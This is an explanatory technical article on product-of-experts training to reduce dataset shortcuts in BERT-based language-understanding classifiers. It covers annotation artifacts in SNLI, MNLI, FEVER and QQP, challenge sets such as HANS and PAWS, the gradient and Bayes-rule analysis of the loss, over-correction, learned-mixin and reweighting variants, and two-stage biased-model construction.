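# Product-of-experts training against dataset shortcuts in language understanding: training the biased and main models in one stage

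## Shortcuts in language datasets and the tests that expose them

Product-of-experts training trains text classifiers on datasets in which a surface pattern predicts many of the labels. A *biased model* captures the pattern, and the training loss is computed on the product of its predictions and those of a *main model*, so the main model learns what the pattern doesn't explain. Only the main model is used after training. In two-stage training, the biased model is trained first and kept fixed while the main model learns, whereas in one-stage training both learn at the same time, often sharing some layers.

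Researchers call a pattern a *dataset bias* or *shortcut* when it predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) explains that these patterns are harmful because their link to the label is likely to change when examples come from elsewhere. Dataset bias differs from social bias, which is prejudice about groups of people, though one dataset can contain both.

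### Three tasks

In *natural language inference* (NLI), a classifier receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford corpus, SNLI, with about 570,000 pairs. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

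Captions describe a narrow range of situations, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls and government reports. The resulting dataset, MNLI, has 433,000 pairs. The training set and the "matched" test set cover the same five genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

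*Fact verification* replaces the premise with evidence and the hypothesis with a claim. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built the FEVER dataset by having annotators extract claims from Wikipedia, alter them, and label 185,445 of them as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For example, the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai".

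The third task, *paraphrase identification*, has two labels. New explains in *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet* that the question-and-answer website Quora released Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 400,000 pairs of user questions, to help developers find redundant ones. The copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, marks "Why do people use Quora instead of Google to find answers to questions?" as a duplicate of "Why use Quora when Google answers almost everything?"

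### How a classifier learns from labelled pairs

Most experiments on one-stage training start from BERT-base, an encoder that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). An encoder turns a text into vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). BERT-base has 110 million parameters and 12 stacked *encoder layers*, each of which turns every token's vector of 768 numbers into a new one. Developers first train it on unlabelled text and then *fine-tune* it, adjusting all its parameters further on the labelled task.

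Inside a layer, *attention* moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's "query" vector with every token's "key" vector, then normalises the results into weights that sum to 1. It builds the token's new vector from the weighted average of all the tokens' "value" vectors. BERT receives the premise and hypothesis as one sequence with a separator between them, so attention is the step that relates the words of one to the words of the other. In this step, a model can also detect that the two sentences share most of their words.

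The sequence opens with an extra token that stands for no word, the CLS token (for "classification"). Its vector after the last layer serves as a summary of the pair. A small added layer, the classification head, turns that vector into one score per label. These scores are the *logits*, and they can be any real numbers. *Softmax* converts them into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

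where *z*ₖ is the logit of label *k* and the sum runs over all labels. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for entailment, neutral and contradiction give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The training loss, *cross-entropy*, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. In this example it comes to 0.41 if the answer is entailment and 2.41 if it is contradiction.

Training changes a model's parameters in proportion to the gradient of the loss. The gradient with respect to a logit is *p*ₖ − 1 for the correct label and *p*ₖ for every other label, so it approaches zero as the correct label's probability approaches 1. Suppose a model uses the word "not" in a hypothesis as a shortcut and already gives contradiction, the correct label, a probability of 0.95. The example then hardly changes the parameters, and the model learns little from it about comparing the hypothesis with the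 premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) also argue, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, that when a heuristic usually gives the right output, the loss does little to make the model learn anything more general.

BERT-base is now an old and small model, so its scores do not show whether current models still use the same shortcuts. The datasets are still in use, however; *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluates large language models on SNLI and MNLI.

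### What gives the label away

A simple test for a shortcut is to withhold half the input. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs, using only the hypotheses. Without the premises, it should do little better than guessing. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, while always choosing the most frequent label scores 34.3%. On MNLI it reached 53.9% (matched) and 52.3% (mismatched), against about 35% for the most frequent label. Other datasets have the same problem. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) cites work by Poliak and colleagues in which hypothesis-only models beat the most frequent label on six of ten NLI datasets.

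The cause is how crowd workers write sentences to order. Workers asked for a false sentence often just negate something, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" signal contradiction. For entailed hypotheses, they tend to replace a specific word with a generic one ("dog" with "animal"), and for neutral ones they tend to add a purpose or a reason. Gururangan and colleagues noticed that the SNLI instructions contain "animals", "outdoors" and the purpose clause "to catch a stick", and suspect that the example primed the workers. No single word is very frequent, though. The 67% comes from many small cues combined, so it is hard to clean the data by deleting a few words.

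Claims in FEVER reveal their labels in much the same way. During trials, Thorne and colleagues found that most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not". They redesigned the annotation interface to discourage this, but the cue remained. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports that 83% of training claims containing "did not" are labelled refuted, as are 90% of those containing "yet to", although only about a fifth of all training claims have that label. A BERT model given only the claims scored 61.7% on a development set where chance is 33.3%.

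Some of that could come from world knowledge, since a model trained on Wikipedia may have learned facts that contradict a claim. Schuster and colleagues tested this with an older sentence encoder, which scored 57.3% with pretrained word vectors and 54.1% with random ones, so world knowledge explains little of the excess. Evidence still helps a great deal, and in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, scores 61.5% on claims alone and 88.9% with the evidence added.

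A model can use word overlap only if it sees both sentences. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist wholly of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. McCoy and colleagues counted such cases in the MNLI training set and found 2,158 labeled entailment and 261 with other labels. They argue that even those 261 are weak evidence against the shortcut, because 133 have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model can handle those with a second shortcut. In QQP, about 1,000 pairs contain exactly the same words, and Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) report in *PAWS* that 80% of those are paraphrases.

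### Test sets that break the shortcut

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same shortcuts, so using them raises a model's score. Accuracy on this kind of test set is called *in-distribution* accuracy. *Out-of-distribution* accuracy is measured on a challenge set, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Here, *robustness* means out-of-distribution accuracy, as it does in *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023). Other authors use the word for stability under small changes to the input.

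The *hard sets* for SNLI and MNLI are the simplest to make. Gururangan and colleagues kept only the test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. DIIN, a strong NLI model of the time, scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, removing the contradictions that contain "no" makes "no" a signal for the other two labels. A model can therefore gain on a hard set by *over-correction*, learning to predict against the shortcut instead of ignoring it. MNLI's test labels are not public, so in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) built further hard sets from the MNLI development data.

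HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, tests whether NLI models rely on word overlap. It covers three versions of this shortcut, each a special case of the one before. For each version, the table gives an example pair where the shortcut fails, the numbers of MNLI training examples that support and contradict it, and BERT's accuracy on the HANS pairs where it fails.

| Shortcut: assume entailment if the hypothesis is... | Pair where this fails | MNLI cases for / against | BERT accuracy where it fails |
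|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 / 261 | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 1,274 / 72 | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 1,004 / 58 | 16% |

For each version, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates that support the shortcut and five that contradict it, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. That makes 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments. Neutral and contradiction were hard to tell apart in these sentences, so HANS merges them into "non-entailment" and counts either answer from a three-label model as that label. A model that always or never answers "entailment" therefore scores 50%.

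This makes the overall HANS score easy to misread. BERT got 95% to 99% of the entailment half right and very little of the non-entailment half, for an average of about 55%. Wang and colleagues list an overall score of 60.2% for the same model. Scores on the non-entailment half also vary between training runs: Sanh and colleagues report a mean of 26.7% over six runs, with a standard deviation of 6 points. A change of a few points on HANS is therefore hard to interpret without separate scores for each half and results from several runs. Crowd workers, by contrast, did about equally well on both halves, scoring 75% on entailment and 77% on non-entailment. Three linguists averaged 97% overall.

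FEVER-Symmetric removes the claim-only shortcut by balancing it. Schuster and colleagues took 239 claim-evidence pairs and wrote for each a second pair with the same label but the contrary facts. Crossing the two gives four pairs:

| | "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons." | "He played for the Giants and no other team." |
|---|---|---|
| "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers." | refuted | supported |
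| "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers." | supported | refuted |

Every claim and every piece of evidence now occurs once with each label. "Did not" therefore doesn't help predict the label, so a claim-only model can only guess between the two labels, and over-correcting for the phrase doesn't help either. BERT's score fell from 86.2% on the ordinary development pairs to 58.3% on the newly written ones. The set has only 956 pairs. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) uses two versions of it, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

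PAWS tests whether paraphrase models rely on word overlap, as HANS does for entailment models. Zhang and colleagues swapped words within real sentences, using a language model to keep the results fluent, and had five people judge whether each pair was a paraphrase. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?", which has the same words but a different meaning. BERT trained on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP but 33.5% on the 677 PAWS test pairs drawn from Quora.

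Only 31.3% of the pairs in the Quora part of PAWS are paraphrases, so a model that rejected every pair would reach about 69% accuracy, twice BERT's, without understanding the sentences. *Mind the Trade-off* reports accuracy on duplicates and non-duplicates separately. Wang and colleagues use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and list 44.0 for BERT. That is no better than a model that always answers "paraphrase", which would get an F1 of about 48 for the paraphrase class at the same label shares.

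### Learning the task without the challenge data

BERT can learn to handle these cases when the training data include them. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to QQP raised BERT's score on PAWS from 33.5% to 85.0% and left its QQP score at 90.5%. But someone has to write or check such examples for every shortcut in every dataset, and a model trained on HANS templates may learn the templates. When McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the added data, BERT handled some of those types well and failed completely on others.

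Product-of-experts training therefore has a stricter goal. The model must learn the task from data that contain the shortcut, without any examples from the challenge set. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues state this condition explicitly and conclude that the developer must know in advance which shortcuts to guard against. Later methods try to reduce the need for this knowledge.

We should expect some loss of in-distribution accuracy, since the shortcut works on the ordinary test set. Schuster and colleagues saw this loss with an earlier method, which gave more weight to training claims whose wording pointed to the wrong label. With this method, BERT gained 3.3 points on the newly written symmetric pairs and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones.

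## What multiplying two predictions does to training

Product-of-experts training combines the two models' predictions label by label. For a given example, let *b*ₖ be the probability that the biased model gives to label *k*, and *m*ₖ the probability from the main model. The ensemble prediction *e*ₖ multiplies the two and rescales the products so that they sum to 1:

*e*ₖ = *b*ₖ · *m*ₖ / Σⱼ (*b*ⱼ · *m*ⱼ)

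The loss is the cross-entropy of this prediction, −log *e*ₜ, where *t* is the correct label. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) call the method "bias product" and credit the underlying idea to Geoffrey Hinton's 2002 work on products of experts.

### The gradient on the main model

Assume for now that the biased model is frozen, as in two-stage training. Let *u*ₖ be its logits and *v*ₖ those of the main model. Multiplying probabilities and renormalising gives the same result as adding logits, so *e* is the softmax of *u*ₖ + *v*ₖ and the loss is

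*L* = −(*u*ₜ + *v*ₜ) + log Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ + *v*ⱼ)

The gradient of the ensemble's cross-entropy loss with respect to the main model's logits is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient with the ensemble's probabilities in place of the main model's. If *e*ₖ is the ensemble's probability for label *k*, the gradient for that label's logit is *e*ₖ − 1 when the label is correct and *e*ₖ otherwise.

Suppose the biased model gives three labels probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the main model gives them (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The products are 0.40, 0.03 and 0.02. Dividing each by their sum, 0.45, gives an ensemble prediction of about (0.89, 0.07, 0.04).

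If label 1 is correct, the shortcut works on this example. The gradient on the main model's logits is (−0.50, 0.30, 0.20) with plain cross-entropy and (−0.11, 0.07, 0.04) with the product, so the main model learns in the same direction but less than a quarter as much. If label 2 is correct, the shortcut fails, and the gradient is (0.50, −0.70, 0.20) with plain cross-entropy and (0.89, −0.93, 0.04) with the product. Training moves logits against the gradient, so the product lowers the logit for label 1 almost twice as much as plain cross-entropy does and barely changes the logit for label 3.

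Sanh and colleagues work through the general pattern with two labels, where each model needs only one logit. Write *u* and *v* for the two models' logits in favour of the correct label. The gradient on *v* is then σ(*u* + *v*) − 1, where σ is the two-label form of softmax. Take a main model that is undecided (*v* = 0):

- If the biased model is confident and right (*u* = 5), the gradient is −0.007, and the example teaches the main model almost nothing.
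- If the biased model is uncertain (*u* = 0), the gradient is −0.5, exactly as in ordinary training.
- If the biased model is confident and wrong (*u* = −5), the gradient is −0.993.

In the last case, training keeps pushing the main model after it has the right answer. At *v* = 5 the main model already gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, and ordinary training would have nearly stopped. But the ensemble still gives that label only 50%, so the gradient is still −0.5. The main model has to be right and also outweigh the biased model's error. Sanh and colleagues checked that MNLI contains such examples, because without them the main model would have no evidence against the shortcut.

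He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, independently arrived at the same loss and split it into two parts. Apart from a constant, it equals the main model's cross-entropy plus the term log Σₖ (*b*ₖ · *m*ₖ). The sum is the dot product of the two models' predictions, which is large when both favour the same label, so minimising it pushes the main model away from whatever the biased model predicts. This term does not contain the correct label, so the cross-entropy has to counteract the push when the shortcut's answer is right.

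The small gradients on shortcut examples shrink the effective training set. He and colleagues found that their models converged slowly under this loss, so they trained BERT for eight epochs (passes through the data) instead of four. Clark and colleagues see a deeper limitation. Ideally, the main model would have to solve the shortcut examples by some other route, but multiplying the predictions mostly removes the need to solve them.

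### The argument from Bayes' rule

There are many ways to combine two predictions, and Clark and colleagues justify multiplication with a short derivation. Split an example *x* into the shortcut features *s* and everything else, *r*. A robust classifier would predict the label from *r* alone. The label's probability given both parts is:

*p*(*k* | *s*, *r*) ∝ *p*(*k* | *r*) · *p*(*s* | *k*, *r*)  (Bayes' rule)

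= *p*(*k* | *r*) · *p*(*s* | *k*)  (assuming independence)

∝ *p*(*k* | *r*) · *p*(*k* | *s*) / *p*(*k*)  (Bayes' rule again)

An ordinary classifier trained on whole examples approximates the left-hand side. The biased model supplies *p*(*k* | *s*). If the product of the two models fits the training data, the main model must supply *p*(*k* | *r*), up to the factor *p*(*k*). Researchers usually can't build *r* directly, since they can't delete word overlap from a pair of sentences and keep their meaning. The main model therefore receives the whole example, and only the loss encourages it to use *r*.

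The factor *p*(*k*) is the *class prior*, the share of each label in the training data. Both models can learn it, and their product then counts it twice. With shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, two models that predict only the prior combine to give the first label 82%. Clark and colleagues leave the factor out because MNLI's three labels are about equally common. When the labels are unequal, as in FEVER, the main model compensates by learning *p*(*k* | *r*) / *p*(*k*), which understates the frequent labels. A later paper, *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020), adds the logarithm of the prior as a separate term so that neither model has to learn it.

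The second line of the derivation needs a stronger assumption, that the shortcut features carry no further information about the rest of the example once we know the label. He et al. assume the same. For the word "not", this means that contradictions with "not" in the hypothesis must resemble those without it in every other respect that bears on the label.

Real data probably don't satisfy this assumption exactly. About half of the MNLI pairs that McCoy and colleagues found to break the overlap shortcut have a negation only in the premise. If such negations are rarer among the other non-entailed pairs, as seems likely, overlap and the remaining evidence are linked even when the label is known. Clark and colleagues themselves write that the assumption "will often be too strong".

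The same derivation explains why the main model tends to drop a shortcut that the biased model has already captured. Suppose the word "not" is the only evidence and correctly implies an 80% chance of contradiction. If both models predict (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), their product gives contradiction 97%, which is overconfident, and the average loss is 0.86. If the main model instead gives all three labels equal probability, the ensemble returns to 80% and the loss falls to 0.64, the lowest possible value. The 2020 paper by Clark and colleagues describes the first case as over-use of shared information, which optimisation should remove from one of the two models. When the biased model is frozen, that information can be removed only from the main model.

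### The optimum and over-correction

We can also ask what the main model would learn if nothing limited it, so that it could produce any probabilities for any input. Cross-entropy, averaged over the data, is lowest when a prediction equals the true distribution of labels, *p*(*k* | *x*). The ensemble can always reach this point as long as the biased model gives no label a probability of zero, because the main model can make up any difference. Setting *e*ₖ equal to *p*(*k* | *x*) and solving for the main model gives

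*m*ₖ ∝ *p*(*k* | *x*) / *b*ₖ

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) use this result in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* to analyse how the biased model affects the main one. Dividing by *b*ₖ leaves exactly *p*(*k* | *r*), the prediction we want, if the biased model is accurate, the independence assumption holds, and the labels are balanced.

When the independence assumption fails, dividing by the biased model's prediction can remove too much. Suppose an example's true distribution is uniform, while the biased model predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The optimal main model then predicts about (0.06, 0.47, 0.47). Under the independence assumption this would be correct, because if all three labels are equally likely despite strong evidence for label 1, the remaining evidence must point firmly against label 1. But something in the example may instead indicate that the shortcut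 doesn't work there, or the biased model may be overconfident. In either case the main model over-corrects, because there is no evidence against label 1.

With two labels, an overconfident biased model can make the main model predict the wrong label. If entailment has a true probability of 0.8 and the biased model gives it 0.9, the optimal main model gives it only 0.31 and so predicts the other label. Xiong and colleagues prove that, in the two-label case, the main model's prediction differs from the best in-distribution answer exactly when the biased model gives that answer more than its true probability.

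They tested the remedy that follows from this, *calibrating* the biased model before using it. In a calibrated model, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. On FEVER, calibration raised the accuracy of a product-trained BERT from 62.0% to 65.9% on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric, and from 84.0% to 87.1% in-distribution. On HANS, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 70.7%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of the uncalibrated runs (3.4 points). The hypothesis-only biased model used on MNLI was underconfident before calibration, and accuracy on the classifier-based hard set stayed at 79.4%.

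If an example's label is certain, so that *p*(*k* | *x*) is 1 for one label and 0 for the others, dividing by *b*ₖ leaves the optimum the same as in ordinary training. The biased model can then affect only how training reaches that optimum.

Research on datasets with rare and common labels shows how the biased model's influence can fade during training. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) describes a common method for such datasets, which adds the logarithm of each label's frequency to its logit during training. This is a product in which the "biased model" predicts the class prior for every example. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) studies such offsets in linear classifiers that can fit all their training data. As the loss approaches zero, the classifier approaches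 the same solution with or without the offsets, because the logits keep growing while the offsets stay fixed. The paper's theorem covers only offsets that depend on the label alone, but the reasoning should carry over to a biased model's logits if they stay bounded. Training for too long could therefore undo some of the product's effect.

### Three artificial shortcuts in MNLI

Seeing over-correction in practice requires a shortcut whose exact strength is known. Clark and colleagues made three such shortcuts by adding a token, "0", "1" or "2", to the start of each MNLI hypothesis, with each token standing for one of the labels.

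- In *Indicator*, the token matches the correct label 80% of the time.
- In *Excluder*, it matches only 3% of the time, so it nearly always rules out one label.
- In *Dependent*, a second token at the end of the hypothesis shows whether the shortcut works. For 80% of the examples the end token is "0", and the opening token matches the label 90% of the time. For the rest the end token is "1", and the opening token is random.

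The biased model predicted the label from the opening token alone, so in Dependent only the main model, a recurrent network, had access to the end token. The out-of-distribution test set had randomised tokens, and the in-distribution test set had the same shortcut as the training data. The table lists out-of-distribution accuracy first, then in-distribution accuracy. "Reweighting" gives less weight to examples that the biased model gets right, and the learned-mixin is a variant of the product.

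| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 / 86.5 | 68.1 / 83.6 | 63.2 / 87.9 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 / 82.7 | 70.4 / 83.3 | 69.8 / 85.5 |
| Product | 76.3 / 81.3 | 77.3 / 80.4 | 71.9 / 85.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 / 81.4 | 77.8 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 77.7 |
| Ordinary, on data with random tokens | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 |

On Indicator and Excluder, where the independence assumption holds by design, training with the product recovers most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. On Dependent, it recovers a little over half. When the end token was "1", the product-trained model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label indicated by the opening token. The opening token is random in these examples, so an unbiased model would average 33%.

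Clark and colleagues explain the gap as compensation. The biased model still relies on the opening token, and the main model detects from the end token that this reliance is misplaced, so it subtracts the biased model's contribution from its own output. The formula for the optimum predicts the same effect. The opening token matches the label in about 79% of all training examples, so if the main model had only the two tokens, its optimal probability for the label named by the opening token would be about 6%. The observed effect is weaker because the main model also has the sentences, which often determine the label.

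BERT's results on HANS suggest that the same thing happens with real sentences. Clark and colleagues used a biased model built on word overlap, and the product raised BERT's overall HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9%. The gain is modest because two large changes partly cancelled out. Averaged over the three versions of the overlap shortcut, accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 26% to 71%, while accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98% to 65%. Over-correction fits both changes. However, the model may simply have stopped using overlap, and rejected true entailments because it had no other way of recognising them. The scores cannot separate these two explanations.

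### Letting the model choose how much to trust the shortcut

The learned-mixin is Clark and colleagues' answer to the failure on Dependent. It gives the biased model a weight *g*(*x*) that can differ from one example to the next:

*e* = softmax(log *m* + *g*(*x*) · log *b*)

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary product, a weight of 0 removes the biased model, and larger weights sharpen its prediction. To compute the weight *g*(*x*), the method takes the dot product of a learned vector with the main model's last hidden layer and passes the result *z* through log(1 + exp(*z*)). This function is always positive, so the weight can never reverse the biased model's preferences.

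On Dependent, the learned weight was 0.00 when the end token marked the shortcut as useless and averaged 1.91 otherwise. The main model no longer had anything to cancel, and it gave the named label an average probability of 34.5%, close to the ideal 33%.

This freedom means the method can turn back into ordinary training. The training loss depends only on the ensemble's prediction, and the main model can use the shortcut as well as the biased model can. If *g*(*x*) falls to zero everywhere, the main model can absorb the shortcut, and the ensemble still predicts the training labels equally well.

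Clark and colleagues observed this on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test whose passages contain a distracting sentence that resembles the question. The biased model selected sentences that shared words with the question. In one setting, the average weight was 0.13, and the learned-mixin scored an F1 of 42.3, compared with 42.5 for ordinary training and 47.2 for the product.

To prevent the collapse, they added a penalty to the loss proportional to the entropy of softmax(*g*(*x*) · log *b*). Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. When the weight *g*(*x*) is zero, the distribution is uniform and its entropy is highest, so the penalty pushes the weight up. On Adversarial SQuAD, the average weight rose to 5.16 and F1 rose to 51.8, but F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions fell from 80.4 to 75.9.

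These gains are probably too favourable, because the strength of the penalty has to be set by hand and Clark and colleagues, lacking a suitable development set, chose it on the test set. Their chosen values range from 0.005 to 2.0 across datasets, so a developer without challenge data would have little basis for choosing one. On HANS, the penalised version of BERT scored 66.2%, below the plain product. The optimum derived above doesn't apply to the learned-mixin, since its weight changes what the main model has to make up for. Xiong and colleagues found that calibrating the biased model, which helped the product on HANS, lowered the learned-mixin's average from 65.5% to 62.7%.

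### Weighting examples instead

A simpler use of the biased model is to leave the main model's prediction alone and multiply each example's loss by a weight. In Clark and colleagues' reweighting baseline, the weight is 1 − *b*ₜ, so an example counts for less the more probability the biased model gives to its correct label. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues propose the *debiased focal loss*, which raises this weight to a power:

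*L* = −(1 − *b*ₜ)^γ · log *m*ₜ

They set γ to 2 throughout. With γ = 1 the formula is the same as reweighting, and with γ = 0 it is plain cross-entropy. To show how the methods differ, the table gives the gradient on the three main logits for the earlier example, where the biased prediction is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the main prediction is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| Method | If label 1 is correct | If label 2 is correct |
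|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (−0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.50, −0.70, 0.20) |
| Reweighting | (−0.10, 0.06, 0.04) | (0.45, −0.63, 0.18) |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.41, −0.57, 0.16) |
| Product | (−0.11, 0.07, 0.04) | (0.89, −0.93, 0.04) |

When the shortcut works, reweighting and the product have almost the same effect here, and the focal loss nearly discards the example. When the shortcut fails, reweighting and the focal loss make the gradient slightly smaller than in ordinary training without changing its direction. Only the product increases the gradient and concentrates it on the shortcut's label.

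The weights also don't depend on the main model's prediction. Suppose label 1 is correct, but the main model gives it 1% and gives label 2 98%. Reweighting still cuts the gradient on label 1 to a fifth, from −0.99 to −0.20. With the product, the gradient is −0.93, because the ensemble is wrong too. The product therefore corrects a main model that has moved too far against the shortcut more strongly than fixed weights do.

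Reweighting works poorly on Excluder because the biased model there can rule out one label but cannot choose between the other two. It gives the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights are almost equal. By the formula, they raise the share of examples that break the pattern only from 3% to between 5% and 6%, which leaves the shortcut nearly intact. Reweighting gained about 2 points on Excluder, compared with 9 for the product. On HANS, however, reweighting gave BERT a slightly higher overall score than the product did (69.2% against 67.9%), and Clark and colleagues noticed high variance between runs.

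Weighting also over-corrects. When the weights depend on the label, the unrestricted optimum is proportional to the true distribution times the weights. For a uniform true distribution and the same biased prediction, reweighting gives (0.10, 0.45, 0.45) and the debiased focal loss gives (0.02, 0.49, 0.49), compared with (0.06, 0.47, 0.47) for the product. A weight of 1/*b*ₜ has the same optimum as the product. Xiong and colleagues tested that weight, and without calibration it scored close to the product on HANS (68.4% and 68.1%) and the first version of FEVER-Symmetric (60.8% and 62.0%).

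A paper that uses the name "product of experts" may train with a different loss. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) divides each example's loss by a power of the biased model's highest probability, whether or not that probability belongs to the correct label, instead of multiplying predictions. An example on which the biased model is confidently wrong therefore loses as much weight as one on which it is equally confident and right, although the confident errors are the best evidence against the shortcut. The weight is also the same for every possible label of a given input, so an unrestricted model has the same optimum as in ordinary training.

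## Building the biased model and training in two stages

Product-of-experts training needs a biased model that has learned the shortcut and little else. The two-stage procedure builds this model first:

1. Choose a biased model that can learn the shortcut but not much of the task, for example one that receives only the hypothesis.
2. Train it on the training labels with ordinary cross-entropy.
3. Run it over the training examples and store its logits, which stay constant from then on.
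4. Train the main model on the complete examples. For each one, add the stored logits to the main model's logits, compute the cross-entropy of the ensemble prediction, and update only the main model.
5. Discard the biased model and test the main model alone.

Because step 3 happens only once, training the main model takes little more compute per example than ordinary fine-tuning. The step can go wrong if the biased model has memorised its training examples, because it then gets them right whether or not they contain the shortcut, and the product also shrinks the gradients of examples without it. Clark and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit overfitting, though they expect very simple models to overfit little.

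Most of the design work goes into building the biased model (step 1). Researchers have used models trained on hand-made features, models given only part of the input, very small networks, and full-size networks trained on few examples.

### Hand-built features

For the word-overlap shortcut in MNLI, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five inputs. Three describe overlap directly: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words occur in the premise, and what percentage of them do. The other two are the average and maximum distance, measured with word vectors, between words in one sentence and their closest match in the other.

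Two constraints keep other information out of the classifier. It must give neutral and contradiction equal probability, so it can only separate entailment from the other two classes. Entailed and non-entailed pairs also have the same total weight in the training data, so the classifier can't learn a class prior.

The HANS results in the previous section used this biased model, and the product raised BERT's accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9%. On MNLI, BERT lost 1.3 points with the product and 0.7 with reweighting. An older recurrent network gained less from the product on HANS (50.6% to 53.7%) and lost more on MNLI (2.1 points). He and colleagues also found that two older networks lost more in-distribution accuracy than BERT did. Removing a shortcut seems to help most when the main model can learn something better.

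He and colleagues call their version of the method DRiFt, for "debias by residual fitting". A residual is what a first model leaves unexplained, and here the main model learns the logits that must be added to the biased model's logits to fit the labels. They tried three biased models, with these accuracies on the SNLI test set and the MNLI development set:

| Biased model | What it receives | SNLI | MNLI |
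|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | nothing | 34.2% | 35.4% |
| BERT, hypothesis only | the hypothesis | 61.8% | 52.5% |
| Hand-built features | shared and unshared words, similarity, negation, length difference | 76.7% | 65.4% |
| Bag of words | the summed word vectors of each sentence | 81.2% | 66.1% |

A more accurate biased model is not necessarily a better one. A classifier that ignores word order but gets 81.2% of SNLI right has probably learned part of the real task, and He and colleagues accept that its accuracy doesn't come from shortcuts alone. Product-of-experts training then discourages the main model from learning that part of the task as well as the shortcuts. They think a well-chosen biased model captures the shortcut precisely, so its accuracy falls sharply on data where the shortcut fails.

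They also tried deleting every training example that the biased model classified correctly. With the bag-of-words model on SNLI, this would remove roughly four-fifths of the data if the model's training accuracy matches its test accuracy. Deleting the examples reduced in-distribution accuracy much more than product-of-experts training did.

DRiFt and Clark and colleagues' product of experts use the same loss. Xiong and colleagues ran them as separate methods with the same overlap features and got 66.5% and 68.1% on HANS, with standard deviations of 4.0 and 3.4 points over five runs. A gap of this size between two methods can therefore come from chance or minor training settings.

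Hand-built features make it clear which shortcut the product is meant to remove. However, someone has to discover the shortcut first, and the main model can still learn any other shortcut in the data.

### Part of the input

A hypothesis-only model needs less preparation because it learns which words predict the label during training. Xiong and colleagues used one to train BERT on MNLI. Accuracy rose from 76.8% to 79.4% on a hard set of examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and from 72.6% to 76.8% on another hard set, whose examples contradict known word patterns. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI fell by one point. On FEVER, training with a claim-only model raised accuracy on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric from 56.5% to 62.0% but lowered in-distribution accuracy by about three points.

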